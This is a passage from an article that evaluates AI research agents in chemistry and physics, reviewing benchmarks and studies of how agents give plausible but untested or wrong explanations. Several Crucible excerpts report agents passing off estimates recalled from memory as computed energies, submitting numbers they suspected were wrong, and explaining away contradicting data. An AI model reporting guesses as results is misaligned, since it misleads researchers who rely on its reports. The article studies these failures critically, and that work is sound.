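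Two boronic acids with basic nitrogen groups gave poor yields, and Rzymkowski and colleagues suggest in the preprint that the nitrogen binds copper and poisons the catalyst. A third, with its nitrogen right next to the boron, did better with TEMPO, and they suggest that this nitrogen may hold the copper close to the bond that has to break. Chemical reasoning is flexible enough to explain both failure and success by the same tendency to bind copper. Such reasoning can be sound, since position often matters, but three molecules are too few to show that it is right here.

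It isn't clear whether people or the model came up with these interpretations. The preprint lists only people as authors, at Molecule.one and OpenAI, and its main text attributes none of the explanation to a model. But OpenAI credits the model with interpreting experimental data. The study is therefore weak evidence about the explanations that agents write after the fact. It does provide a model's expectations before an experiment and a team's explanation afterward, for the same reaction.

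The same laboratory has since worked with Google's model Gemini 4. According to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, Gemini and Maria conceived and validated a new process in 31 days. The process joins an amine to an aldehyde and then removes the nitrogen between them, leaving the two pieces linked through carbon. A trade report, *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, adds that most of the resulting molecular frameworks have no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. These claims are about results, so chemists can check a product's structure or search a catalogue for it without knowing how the nitrogen leaves.

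### What cases can and cannot establish

The platinum study is enough to show that the behaviour occurs. An agent that had the published values used a textbook theory to explain a trend that contradicted it, then attributed the mismatch to method. The study also gives readers signs to look for, such as a prediction marked "confirmed" that almost any numbers would have satisfied, or a list of technical differences that nobody has tried removing.

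Cases like these can't show how often this happens, however many there are, because the people who built the systems chose which runs to publish and had reasons to include both impressive results and instructive failures. Some errors are also harder to detect than others. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues could see that the February trend was wrong because chemists had already worked out the right one. If nobody had studied the complex, the same poster would have looked fine and might have been counted as a success. Estimating a rate requires a large set of reports that the agents' builders did not pick, and graders who apply the same rules to each report.

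## What graders find in agents' reports and run records

Since late 2025, several groups have graded agents' work in bulk. Some asked experts to check statements from finished reports, while others examined the traces behind the results or scored the results against known answers. Most wanted to measure accuracy or scientific reasoning in general, so some of their findings are more relevant than others to after-the-fact explanations.

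### Experts check three Kosmos reports

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent from Edison Scientific that analyses datasets. A scientist supplies the data and a broad objective. For up to 12 hours, Kosmos alternates between running analyses and searching the literature, and it keeps summaries of the results in a shared store that guides its next tasks. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. It ends each run by writing three or four reports, in which every statement cites either a code notebook or a publication.

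To measure accuracy, the team took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and sorted them by origin. Data-analysis statements came from code, literature statements came from papers, and synthesis statements combined ideas from several findings. Experts then judged whether each statement was supported or refuted, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited for it.

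The grading instructions differed by type of statement. For a data-analysis statement, the expert wrote a new analysis of the same dataset, which had to support the central idea but not match every number. For a literature statement, the expert looked for published support and marked the statement refuted if any part was obviously wrong. Synthesis statements are harder to check by either method, because an expert can confirm each of the parts without confirming the connection between them, so their grades probably depended more on the expert's judgement.

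The experts supported 85.5% of the data-analysis statements, 82.1% of the literature statements and 57.9% of the synthesis statements, or 79.4% overall. The only counts that give these percentages for a total of 102 statements are 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19. The synthesis percentage is very uncertain because it is based on just 19 statements. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 77%, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

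The gap between synthesis statements and the rest is probably real. If all statement types were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. But the test assumes the statements are independent, and statements from the same report can share a mistake.

The 57.9% figure for synthesis statements doesn't measure what share of Kosmos's mechanisms are true, or what share it tested. Some of those statements may not be about mechanisms, and an expert could support an explanation because it agrees with the literature, even if nothing in the run tested it. Mitchener and colleagues think the score is low because Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They also report that independent evaluators found Kosmos's claims excessively strong.

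### Mechanisms in the Kosmos studies

One of the Kosmos studies concerns solar cells made from perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well. Researchers make these cells by spinning a wet film onto a surface and then heating, or annealing, it. Quality varies because the temperature, humidity and solvent vapour in the surrounding air affect how the crystals form. Kosmos received sensor readings of these conditions, along with the performance of each finished cell, from an experiment that two of the Kosmos paper's authors had worked on. Its instructions included a warning that it had previously miscalculated one of the performance measures.

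Kosmos trained a statistical model to predict which cells would perform well and ranked the conditions by their influence on the predictions, with humidity during annealing first. Cells failed above about 60 grams of water per cubic metre when the air was also warmer than about 70 °C. The original researchers had found much the same pattern with a different kind of model. Kosmos also found that a cell's current fell steadily as the vapour of one solvent increased during spinning. The researchers had not reported this trend, but they later confirmed it with their own fit.

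These findings would help someone make better cells, but they don't explain why humid air ruins them. Water might attack the crystals, for example, or change how fast they grow, and a ranking of conditions doesn't show which. Any explanation added to these results would be untested, even if the results held up.

In another study, Kosmos did try to choose between two mechanisms. It analyzed data from the brains of 17 mice, some of which had entered a cold, hibernation-like state. The cold mice had higher levels of several nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA and RNA). Cells can make nucleotides from scratch or recycle them from used parts. Kosmos reasoned that if the cells were making more from scratch, nucleotide levels should rise and fall with those of the raw materials. It found no strong correlation and concluded that recycling was responsible. Mitchener and colleagues point out that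 measuring the activity of either pathway requires data over time, and these data came from a single point in time. Kosmos was right to look for a test that could distinguish the two mechanisms, but it didn't have the data for one.

In a study of scarring in heart muscle, a result from Kosmos held up, but the researchers found no support for the mechanism it proposed. Kosmos found genetic evidence that the protein SOD2 protects against scarring, and the researchers' own analysis gave a very similar effect. Kosmos then proposed that a particular genetic variant disrupts a binding site for a small regulatory RNA. The researchers checked databases of such sites and found none predicted at that position, though they still consider some regulation of this general kind possible.

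### An outside test against random genes

The Kosmos team graded its own system, although it used outside experts. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) independently checked three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated about radiation biology. They rebuilt the analyses and tested whether randomly chosen genes would have done equally well.

The first hypothesis was that the activity of DNA-repair genes before irradiation would correlate with the strength of the response from p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. Across four cell lines, the correlation was −0.40, and 75.6% of random five-gene sets gave one at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis false, and suspect that Kosmos had built a convincing story for it from known biology. "Unsupported" would be fairer, because four cell lines are too few to settle the question either way. They can be ranked in only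 24 orders, so even a perfect rank match, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in 12.

The second hypothesis was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, predicts how strongly breast cancer cells respond to radiation. OGT did no better than a typical random gene, but CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. The third hypothesis was that a 12-gene score could predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. The score ranked patients better than most random scores did, but the size of its effect was unremarkable. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery and the 12-gene score as uncertain.

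Even the CDO1 result needs some caution. It was tested on the data that Kosmos had already analysed, and 0.39% of 10,000 random genes is still 39 genes. If Kosmos picked CDO1 after searching thousands of genes for a strong correlation, it would naturally beat most genes picked at random. The chemistry agent that compares its barriers with 20 computed properties has the same problem. New cell lines would be a better test, but even if CDO1 does predict the response, it may not cause it.

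Three hypotheses are far too few to estimate an error rate. The study's main contribution is a method that can expose a weak result even when the explanation for it sounds convincing.

### Labelling the steps of a run

A finished report leaves out most of what the agent did. Ríos-García and colleagues studied the run records. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains, most of them in chemistry or materials science. Some tasks mainly required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation. Others required it to identify something unknown, such as a molecule's structure from its spectra or the metal ions in a solution.

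They then labelled a balanced sample of the traces. They gave each relevant step a label such as hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement or commitment, and linked the steps to show which test addressed which hypothesis and which evidence informed or contradicted it. Suppose an agent writes that a solution may contain silver, adds chloride, sees a white solid and concludes that silver is present. The labels would be hypothesis, test, evidence and judgement, linked in a chain. Lead also forms a white solid with chloride, so a careful agent would add ammonia as a second test of the same hypothesis, because ammonia dissolves the silver compound but not the lead one.

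Once the steps are in this form, a program can search them for patterns. A hypothesis with no test is an untested claim, and a result that no later step uses is ignored evidence. Revision after refutation means the agent changed a hypothesis because evidence contradicted it. Converging evidence means several separate tests addressed one hypothesis.

The paper's main text and its appendix give noticeably different rates. The table shows the percentage of traces that contain each pattern.

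| Pattern | Overall (main text) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (appendix) | GPT-4o (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 68 | 88 | 88 |
| Untested claim | 53 | 66 | 62 |
| Revision after refutation | 26 | 4 | 1 |
| Converging evidence | 7 | at most 1 | at most 1 |

The study's third model, GPT-OSS-120B, is unlikely to explain the gap. If each model supplied a third of the traces, about 73% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces would have had to show belief revision after refutation to bring the overall figure to 26%. The rate of revision is therefore quite uncertain, but in both sets of figures untested claims were common and converging evidence was rare.

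The rates are also easy to misread. "Ignored evidence in 68% of traces" means that 68% of traces contained at least one result the agent didn't use, not that agents ignored 68% of results. A long run can produce dozens of tool outputs, some of them trivial. The rate was highest, at 82%, in the procedural domains, where an unused output may do little harm, and was 60% in the domains that required the agent to work out something hidden. Similarly, an agent can revise a hypothesis after refutation only if something refutes it, so the absence of this pattern isn't a fault in a run where the first guess was correct.

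The figure for untested claims is more directly relevant to explanations. It rose to 63% of traces in the domains where the agent had to infer something hidden, which is where testing matters most. A trace counts even if the agent considered the untested hypothesis only in passing and left it out of the final answer, so 63% is not the share of reports with an untested mechanism. But an agent writing a report could draw on any of those hypotheses.

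Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, although it was also one of the models under study. On a sample of 25 traces, its labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. Each label needed a supporting quotation from the trace. Automatic checks often found that the quotation wasn't word for word, and the researchers kept those labels with a warning. The agreement is reassuring, but 25 traces are not many, and agreement on individual steps doesn't guarantee that the patterns built from them are right. A model may also use a result without mentioning it in the trace, and labelling the text can't detect that.

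### Why changing the scaffold made little difference

Ríos-García and colleagues tested each model with two scaffolds. In one, the model wrote its reasoning and tool calls together as text. In the other, it called tools through a structured interface. They estimated each model's reasoning ability from a separate set of questions about each domain, then fitted a statistical model to the results to see what influenced success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation explained by the statistical model, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

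Their conclusion that better scaffolds alone can't repair these reasoning habits is stronger than the comparison supports. Both scaffolds were fairly ordinary, and neither forced the agent to name rival hypotheses or run a test that could distinguish between them. Later experiments address whether imposing that kind of structure can help.

The researchers also inserted steps from an earlier run into an agent's conversation. When the agent was building a machine-learning model to predict material properties, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve its results. In structure determination and ion identification, early steps barely helped, and agents improved only when they received almost all of a successful run. Inserting the late steps of a failed run cut the success rate in those two domains to 12% or less. The agents tended to continue the flawed reasoning they were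 given. An agent that writes a wrong explanation into its own context early in a run may have similar difficulty abandoning it.

### Chemistry tasks with checkable answers

Labelling a trace involves judgement about what each step means. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by checking only what agents submitted. The benchmark contains 1,078 chemistry tasks, from designing molecules and planning syntheses to computing energies and interpreting spectra. Agents had 75 specialised tools, and fixed programs graded their answers. A computed reaction barrier, for example, counted as correct within 2 kcal/mol of a reference value. That tolerance is sensible for the method, but it is larger than the 1.4 kcal/mol difference between the barriers for the invented catalysts A and B, so an agent could pass on both barriers and still rank the catalysts in the wrong order.

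The best of 14 models, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 out of 1 with tools and 0.239 without them. All 14 models still gave wrong energies in some runs where every calculation had finished and time had not run out. Liu and colleagues publish detailed excerpts from individual runs, and in several of them an agent's chemical reasoning leads it away from the right answer.

#### The dismissed catalyst poison

In one task, GLM-5.3 had to predict the yield of a palladium-catalysed reaction with an isoxazole, a small ring compound, as an additive. It considered whether the isoxazole might poison the catalyst but dismissed the idea as "speculative". It predicted a yield of 80%, but the measured yield was 0.5%.

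The agent had thought of a mechanism that would have led to a much better prediction, but it gave more weight to the general rule that such reactions work well. The low yield still doesn't prove that the isoxazole poisoned the palladium, because the benchmark tested only the yield and something else could have stopped the reaction. A report that now gave poisoning as the cause would itself contain an untested claim.

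DeepSeek-V4-Pro made a similar error on a related reaction. Its reasoning included the possibility that some additives might reduce the yield to zero, but it then predicted 88%. The measured yield was 1%. For reactions with yields below 20%, only one of the models' 140 predictions came within 10 percentage points of the measured yield, and every model's average prediction was too high. The best score on this kind of task was 0.26, which a program could equal by answering 83% every time. Published chemistry contains many more successful reactions than failed ones, which may partly explain the high predictions.

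#### Energies without calculations

In another task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to find the energy difference between two shapes of the same molecule. It planned eight calculations, but the software rejected four because they would take too long. The remaining results were, in the agent's words, "not enough" for the method it had chosen, so it filled the gap by scaling a correction it had calculated for the other shape. It submitted 4.50 kcal/mol, twice the reference value. The difference between two shapes is small compared with their total energies, so it depends on precisely the details that were guessed by scaling. A reader who saw only "4.50 kcal/mol" could not tell that part of it was an estimate.

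MiMo-V2.6-Flash went further in a comparison of two isomers, molecules with the same atoms connected differently. It started two demanding calculations but ran out of time before getting any energies. It then added up rough estimates of chemical effects from memory, including the loss of conjugation (a stabilising pattern of alternating double bonds), and submitted +7.0 kcal/mol. The reference value was −4.8, so the answer had the wrong sign. The agent had used an explanation to produce a number that was supposed to come from a calculation, and reported it in the same format as a computed energy.

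#### The negative barrier

In a third case, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning reported a barrier of −14.0 kcal/mol for an SN2 reaction, in which an incoming group replaces another on a carbon atom. The problem wasn't the negative sign, since the attraction between an ion and a neutral molecule in a gas can pull the energy of the transition state below that of the separate starting materials. For a similar reaction in the benchmark, between hydroxide and fluoromethane, the accepted reference value is −2.7 kcal/mol.

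The problem was the basis set, the functions that describe the electrons. A negative ion holds its extra electron loosely, so a calculation needs spread-out "diffuse" functions to describe it. Without them, the calculated energy of the separate ion is usually too high, which makes the barrier look too low. All six of Nemotron's calculations finished normally, so no error message revealed the problem.

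DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same mistake on the hydroxide reaction and calculated a barrier of −12.7 kcal/mol. In its trace, it questioned whether the barrier could be negative, then suggested that attraction between the ion and the molecule could explain the result. That mechanism is real, but it fits −12.7 as well as −2.7, so it couldn't reveal the error of 10 kcal/mol, which corresponds to a factor of about 20 million in the reaction rate at room temperature. The agent noticed the missing diffuse functions after it had used up its computing time, and submitted the number anyway.

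Here the explanation was chemically sound but the number was wrong, so a reader who checked only the chemistry would have missed the error. In the platinum study, by contrast, Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues could reject the agent's explanation because it contradicted the trend.

#### Evidence that agents explained away

Sometimes the agent had the evidence it needed but disregarded it. When Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was trying to identify a molecule from its spectra, a tool reported that its leading candidate had the wrong chemical formula. The agent still ranked that candidate first, calling it the "most plausible real compound", and ranked one with the right formula second.

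GLM-5.3-Flash worked out most of another molecule's structure but put a fluorine atom in the wrong place. A signal that should have been present was missing, and the agent suggested that the software behind the data had left it out. While identifying crystals in a heated powder, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash decided that a calcium phosphate was not present despite an apparent match. It then included the compound in its answer anyway, because it had guessed the starting materials and expected them to produce that compound.

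Expectations also limited which experiments agents tried. In one set of tasks, an agent had a fixed number of experiments in which to find the best conditions for a reaction, using yields from a published screen. Liu and colleagues scored each attempt as

score = (best yield found − expected best from random choices) / (best possible yield − expected best from random choices)

with negative scores counted as zero. In the Suzuki–Miyaura reactions, a common way to join two carbon fragments, the simple ligand triphenylphosphine usually gave the highest average yield. Four models, including the three with the best overall scores, started with more elaborate ligands and rarely tested it, and they did worse on these reactions than the other ten did. Ling-3.0-Flash, only twelfth overall, had the best average score for optimisation, at 0.464.

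#### A case where the agent checked its work

Agents can also gather converging evidence for an answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to predict how much energy a small nitrate molecule releases when it dissolves in water, and two standard methods gave answers 5 kcal/mol apart. It made a third estimate from recalled values for the molecule's vapour pressure and solubility, which agreed with one of the methods. It also varied the molecule's shape and parts of the calculation to see whether the result changed. Its answer was −5.54 kcal/mol, close to the experimental value of −5.73. Ríos-García and colleagues rarely found this kind of evidence, and here it came from the same model that explained away a bad barrier.

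Liu and colleagues selected these examples, which show how such errors happen but not how common they are. The scores measure how often answers were wrong, but they don't cover explanations, so an agent can get full marks for a correct number even if its explanation is wrong. Grading the explanation requires tasks for which the researchers know the true mechanism.

### Identifying an unknown chemical

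In *ChemDeduce* (2026), a model had to identify an unknown chemical by requesting experiments from a simulated laboratory for up to ten rounds. Eight models each attempted 200 chemicals three times. Cai, Tang and colleagues looked at both the answers and the steps that led to them.

The researchers also used a judge model, a language model that evaluates another model's work, to score the reasoning out of 100. Up to 15 points were for interpreting observations faithfully. The eight models scored similarly on this part, which Cai and colleagues regard as a relatively stable skill. Scores varied more on whether the evidence was enough to single out one chemical, where GPT-5.6-Sol, the most accurate model, scored 18.48 out of 30.

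In their analysis of wrong answers, however, an average of 37.3% of a model's errors were misreadings, in which the answer contradicted evidence the model already had. Another 42.5% were premature conclusions. The models didn't know how many rounds they had, so an approaching deadline can't explain why they stopped early. These figures could be consistent with the steady scores for interpretation, since a model might interpret most observations correctly and still fail because it misread an important one.

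The overall accuracy figures count runs that ended without an answer as wrong. The last column of the table shows each model's accuracy only for runs in which it gave an answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct, all runs | No answer | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 67.3 | 16.5 | 81 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 60.7 | 17.0 | 73 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 55.0 | 12.3 | 63 |
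| GLM-5.3 | 48.8 | 38.0 | 79 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.5 | 49.5 | 78 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 33.2 | 41.0 | 56 |
| Grok-4.3 | 29.2 | 37.8 | 47 |
| Kimi-K3 | 23.8 | 60.2 | 60 |

GLM-5.2 solved fewer than half of the cases, but when it gave an answer, it was right almost as often as GPT-5.6-Sol. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the runs without an answer may have involved harder chemicals. But for someone who has to rely on a report, a missing conclusion is usually less of a problem than a wrong one. Three of the models that often ran out of rounds improved when Cai and colleagues allowed 20 rounds, but gained little more from 30.

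The laboratory was a text simulation with few of the complications of real samples, such as contamination. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ran the simulation, but replacing it changed accuracy by no more than five percentage points in a test with three of the models. The task was to identify a substance, which is easier to check than an explanation of why a reaction happens.

### Whether newer models do better

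Newer models do get more answers right. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a 2025 model and the only one in both the trace study and Crucible, scored 0.389 on Crucible, while the best 2026 model scored 0.545. It identified the correct structure from spectra in 33% of attempts, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But the best result on yield prediction came from another 2025 model, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

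There is much less evidence about whether newer models test their explanations more often. The trace study covered GPT-4o from 2024 and two models from 2025, and none of the later studies applied the same labels to newer models. Of the models in the trace study, the stronger ones wrote down more hypotheses and gathered more evidence, but they connected the two in much the same way as the weaker ones. Crucible included no Claude, Gemini, GPT-5 or GPT-6 models, and none of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

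In ChemDeduce, accuracy rose from 39.5% for GLM-5.2 to 48.8% for GLM-5.3, mostly because the newer model answered more often. When it did answer, it was right about as often as before. Stronger and weaker models also made different kinds of mistakes. Misreading the evidence accounted for 58% of Kimi-K3's errors, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Qwen3.8-Max mostly went wrong by concluding too early. If this pattern extends to mechanisms, better models will contradict their own data less often but still stop before running the test that would distinguish one explanation from another.

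## Experiments in which the true mechanism is known

Some researchers build the system under study themselves so that they can grade explanations, which Crucible couldn't do. They write the rule that generates the data, hide it from the agent, and later compare it with the agent's answer and the agent's reason for it. Researchers can use a labelled trace to find claims that went untested, and knowing the rule also lets them check whether those claims are false.

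The method works only if the agent can get data that distinguish the rival explanations. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives a simple example of data that can't. An object circles a centre that pulls on it, and the pull might weaken with the square of the distance, as gravity does, or grow in proportion to the distance, as a spring's does. If the object stays at one distance, even an endless, perfect recording of its motion fits both laws. But if it starts at twice that distance, its acceleration falls to a quarter under the first law and doubles under the second.

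### A particle detector with a known answer

The main study of right results with wrong explanations comes from particle physics. In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism…*, Eulig (2026) gave agents a simulation of a single light detector buried in glacial ice. Fast charged particles give off a faint glow in ice, called Cherenkov light. A muon travels in a long straight line and emits this light at a fixed angle, so the light from one short stretch of its path reaches the detector within a few nanoseconds. An electron sets off a compact shower of other particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. The agents had to find out whether arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons passing 10 to 25 metres from the detector.

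One measure that works is the share of photons that arrive very soon after the first one:

early fraction = (photons arriving less than W after the first) / (all photons in the event)

With a window W of about one nanosecond, the early fraction at 10 metres is roughly twice as high for muons as for electrons. An alternative measure is the standard deviation of the arrival times, which is nearly the same for both particles at 10 metres but 2 to 4 nanoseconds larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres.

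When Eulig removed the latest 5% of photons from each event, the muon spread at 10 metres fell from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds, far more than it would have if the photons had arrived evenly. A few late photons therefore cause most of the spread, though someone who looked only at the longer distances might attribute muons' larger spread to the long path their light comes from. Some of the late photons have scattered in the ice, and others come from electrons that the muon knocks loose. The simulation labels each photon with its origin, and those electrons account for 20–30% of the photons in muon events. The agents had these labels in their data files, but 16 of the 20 main reports never mention the electrons.

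### Seven wrong explanations in 28 runs

Claude Opus 4.6 did 20 runs, five with each of four prompts. The first prompt gave little more than the research question. The second required five steps, including a section titled "What could be wrong". The third gave the formula for the early fraction and the physics behind it. The fourth named both measures but included the false claim that electrons should produce more early light. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did one run with each prompt.

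Eulig counted a run as a correct answer with a wrong mechanism if the agent's own data supported its result but not its explanation. Either the data contradicted the agent's physics, or the agent extended its claim to conditions that its evidence didn't cover. The table shows how many runs met this definition.

| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 models |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
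| Five required steps | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Correct measure supplied | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| False belief planted | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

An earlier abstract of *Position* counted four Gemini runs instead of three. The fourth was probably an open-ended run in which Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed almost complete separation at 10 metres. Eulig recomputed the separation from that run's data and found it close to chance, so the final version treats the run as a plain failure.

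When the prompt supplied the correct measure, all five Claude runs used it properly and noticed that it became unreliable at 25 metres, where only about four photons arrived per event. None of the five open-ended runs, whose prompts did not include the measure, came up with it.

The five required steps seem to have fixed the problem in Claude, but the evidence is weak. A difference of three in five runs versus none in five would arise by chance about one time in six. Four of the five Claude runs also settled on measures, such as the number of photons, for which they gave no mechanism, so they avoided a wrong explanation by not offering one. With the same steps, both Gemini runs gave a wrong explanation.

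### Episode 19

In the nineteenth run, Claude's prompt included the planted belief. Claude measured the early fraction with a one-nanosecond window and got 0.365 for muons and 0.170 for electrons at 10 metres, 0.365 and 0.200 at 20 metres, and 0.363 and 0.338 at 25 metres. It concluded from these figures that the belief was false. Claude reached the same conclusion in the other four runs with this prompt.

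The prompt then asked for the single best measure and a physical explanation of why it works. The agent chose the spread of arrival times. It claimed that a muon's light must arrive over 10 to 15 nanoseconds because it comes from a wide range of positions. But in its own table, the muon spread at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds, barely above the 6.52 for electrons, and the difference should be largest at that distance according to its explanation. The agent also rejected the early fraction because it considered the direction of the difference unreliable, but its one-nanosecond figures were higher for muons at every distance.

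The spread separated the particles at 20 and 25 metres, so Eulig counts the result as correct. The prompt had required the measurement that exposed the false belief, but it did not require a test of the agent's own explanation. Even so, a reader who had just watched the agent discard a false belief on the evidence might well have trusted its next claim more.

### Why stating the limits did not help

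Three of the open-ended runs show that an agent can be honest about where a result holds and still be wrong about its cause. These agents also measured early light, but their time window varied by event, covering the first 20–25% of the time between the event's first and last photon. At 10 metres, this window contained on average 92% of the photons in an electron event and 69% in a muon event. At 25 metres, it contained 51% in both.

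The agents correctly reported that their method got weaker with distance, but their explanation of why it worked was false. They said the electron's compact shower produces a sharper burst of early light. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the same events at 10 metres gave an early fraction of 0.37 for muons and only 0.17 for electrons.

The method actually worked because electron events contained far more photons, with a median of 114 against 14. With more photons, it is more likely that one arrives very late, and a single late photon lengthens the event's window. Suppose two events start equally sharply, with nearly all their photons arriving evenly over 20 nanoseconds, and differ only in when the last photon arrives. If it arrives at 200 nanoseconds, the first quarter of the window lasts 50 nanoseconds and contains almost all the photons. If it arrives at 40 nanoseconds, the first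 quarter lasts 10 nanoseconds and contains about half of them.

None of these agents had calculated the early fraction with a fixed window, so their explanations didn't contradict any figure in their reports. The conflict appeared only when Eulig reanalysed their events. That makes their mistake more forgivable than the one in episode 19, but harder for a reader to notice. Similarly, a chemist who adds "in toluene, below 60 °C" to a wrong mechanism narrows the claim but doesn't correct it.

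### Two checks on an explanation

In the regime-shift check, one of two checks Eulig proposes, someone turns the agent's explanation into a prediction about direction, such as "muons should have the larger spread", and tests it under neighbouring conditions that the agent didn't use to support its claim. If the prediction fails, a person reviews the claim before anyone relies on it. This check flagged episode 19 and the three Gemini runs. In all four, the agent's own tables contained the data needed for the check.

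The other three runs needed a different check, because those agents had already said that their measure faded with distance. Eulig recomputed the known measure, the early fraction with a fixed window, on their events. Muons scored higher on it, which contradicted the explanation. This check works only if a sound measure is already known, so it is more useful for benchmarks and replications than for new research.

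Together the checks flagged all seven runs, but Eulig designed them after classifying the runs, so this result doesn't show how well the checks would work on new runs. An explanation that passes the regime-shift check may still be wrong, since a wrong explanation can predict the right direction in the next case too.

The check can also raise false alarms when there is little data. Gemini 2.5 Flash had claimed that muons have the larger spread, but in its own run at 25 metres the electrons did, by 8.89 to 8.04 nanoseconds. When Eulig pooled many runs, the muons again had the larger spread. The check had flagged a chance fluctuation, but the agent was still wrong to blame the reversal on photon scattering without testing for it. At 25 metres, the early fraction came out in the wrong order in 11 of 26 single runs, so a check based on one run there would reject the true mechanism about four times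 in ten.

### How much the study supports

Eulig claims only that this kind of error exists. Seven cases in two families of models are enough to show that, but too few to estimate how common it is. The error occurred in three of five open-ended runs, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 23% to 88% for the true rate. The total of 4 in 20 isn't a rate for any realistic situation, because it includes five runs in which the prompt revealed the answer.

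Eulig was also the only person to classify the runs, and did so after they had finished. The simulation data are public, so others can recompute the numbers, but they may interpret the reports' claims differently. The change from four Gemini cases to three shows how much a count this small depends on the classification rules. The models are also older than the strongest ones available at the end of 2026.

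The type of error should carry over to chemistry, but the error rates do not. A catalyst, like a detector measure, can perform well under the conditions tested and be given a textbook explanation that fails under the next set of conditions. Explanations are also harder to check in chemistry. The detector simulation records what produced each photon, whereas a DFT calculation returns only energies. A researcher can easily change the distance to a detector and nothing else, but a new solvent or substituent (a group attached to the molecule) usually changes several things at once.

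A chemist can use this by choosing a case in which the claimed cause, if real, would reverse the result. In the invented example of catalysts A and B, the bulkier group, tert-butyl, gave the slower reaction. The agent could next compare a methyl group, which is small and donates electrons slightly, with a perfluoro-tert-butyl group, which is bulky and withdraws electrons strongly. The bulkier group should now give the faster reaction if electron withdrawal speeds it up, but the slower one again if crowding slows it down. The agent should decide in advance how large a difference would count, because a very small one could come from errors in the calculation.

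Changing the solvent can also sometimes test an explanation. Suppose a report says that a reaction is fast because charge builds up in the transition state. Polar solvents stabilise charge, so a more polar solvent should make the reaction faster, or slower if the charge is more concentrated in the starting materials.

### Choosing between twenty catalytic mechanisms

Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the same general method to simulated chemical reactions. They took 20 possible mechanisms by which a catalyst turns a starting material into a product, and made 200 reactions from them by varying the rate constants. In some mechanisms the catalyst gradually stops working, and in others the product blocks it or two catalyst molecules pair up. An agent can run up to five experiments on each reaction, choosing the starting amounts of catalyst, starting material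 and product. After each experiment, a program fits all 20 mechanisms to the data so far and reports how well each one fits.

Several of these mechanisms can look alike in an ordinary experiment. For example, if a reaction slows down unexpectedly, the catalyst may be losing activity or the product may be blocking it. The agent could distinguish the two by adding product at the start. This should slow the reaction immediately only if the product blocks the catalyst.

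The strongest of the ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose experiments that identified the true mechanism more often than two standard methods did. One method spreads experiments evenly over the possible conditions, and the other uses earlier results to look for conditions that will reduce uncertainty. A program that could simulate all the candidate mechanisms before choosing an experiment did even better.

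Kuroki and colleagues also had two judge models score the agents' reasoning. Weaker agents were often good at identifying which mechanisms the data favoured and how those mechanisms differed. They were less reliable at predicting what each mechanism would produce in the next experiment, and at designing an experiment to distinguish between them. Two researchers with chemistry expertise annotated 60 traces, and their annotations support the finding about prediction better than the one about design. A similar agent might describe the steric and electronic explanations of a barrier well but fail to identify which calculation would distinguish between them.

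The benchmark's accuracy score measures how informative an agent's experiments were, because the fitting program, not the agent, picks the best mechanism. The agents also received all 20 candidate mechanisms at the start. In real research, an agent would have to think of the candidates itself and might miss the true one.

### Formulas that fit but have the wrong structure

When an agent infers an equation from measurements, researchers can check separately whether the equation gives the right numbers and whether it contains the right terms. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *NewtonBench*, a set of problems with altered physical laws. The hidden law combined a force that pulls an object back towards its resting position with a nonlinear damping force that slows it down.

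PySR, a program that searches for formulas, fitted the data closely but added a sine term that wasn't in the true law. A language model on its own gave a simplified textbook formula for an oscillator that left out the damping. The researchers' own system, LLM-AutoSciLab, recovered both parts. It estimated one coefficient as 0.4915, where the true value was 0.5, and the damping exponent to within about 1%.

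Across all the NewtonBench problems that Kabra and colleagues used, PySR's formulas were numerically exact 74.5% of the time but had the right structure only 24.1% of the time. The figures for LLM-AutoSciLab were 81.5% and 67.6%. LLM-AutoSciLab prompts a language model for several hypotheses, then runs the experiment on which their predictions differ most. Its performance dropped substantially when Kabra and colleagues removed this method of choosing experiments.

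They also tested the system on simulated enzyme reactions, where it had to work out how the rate depends on conditions such as concentration and acidity. The language model alone recovered none of the rate laws. It often wrote plausible ones, but they tended to be generic textbook forms that it hadn't tested. The model was GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, so a stronger one might do better.

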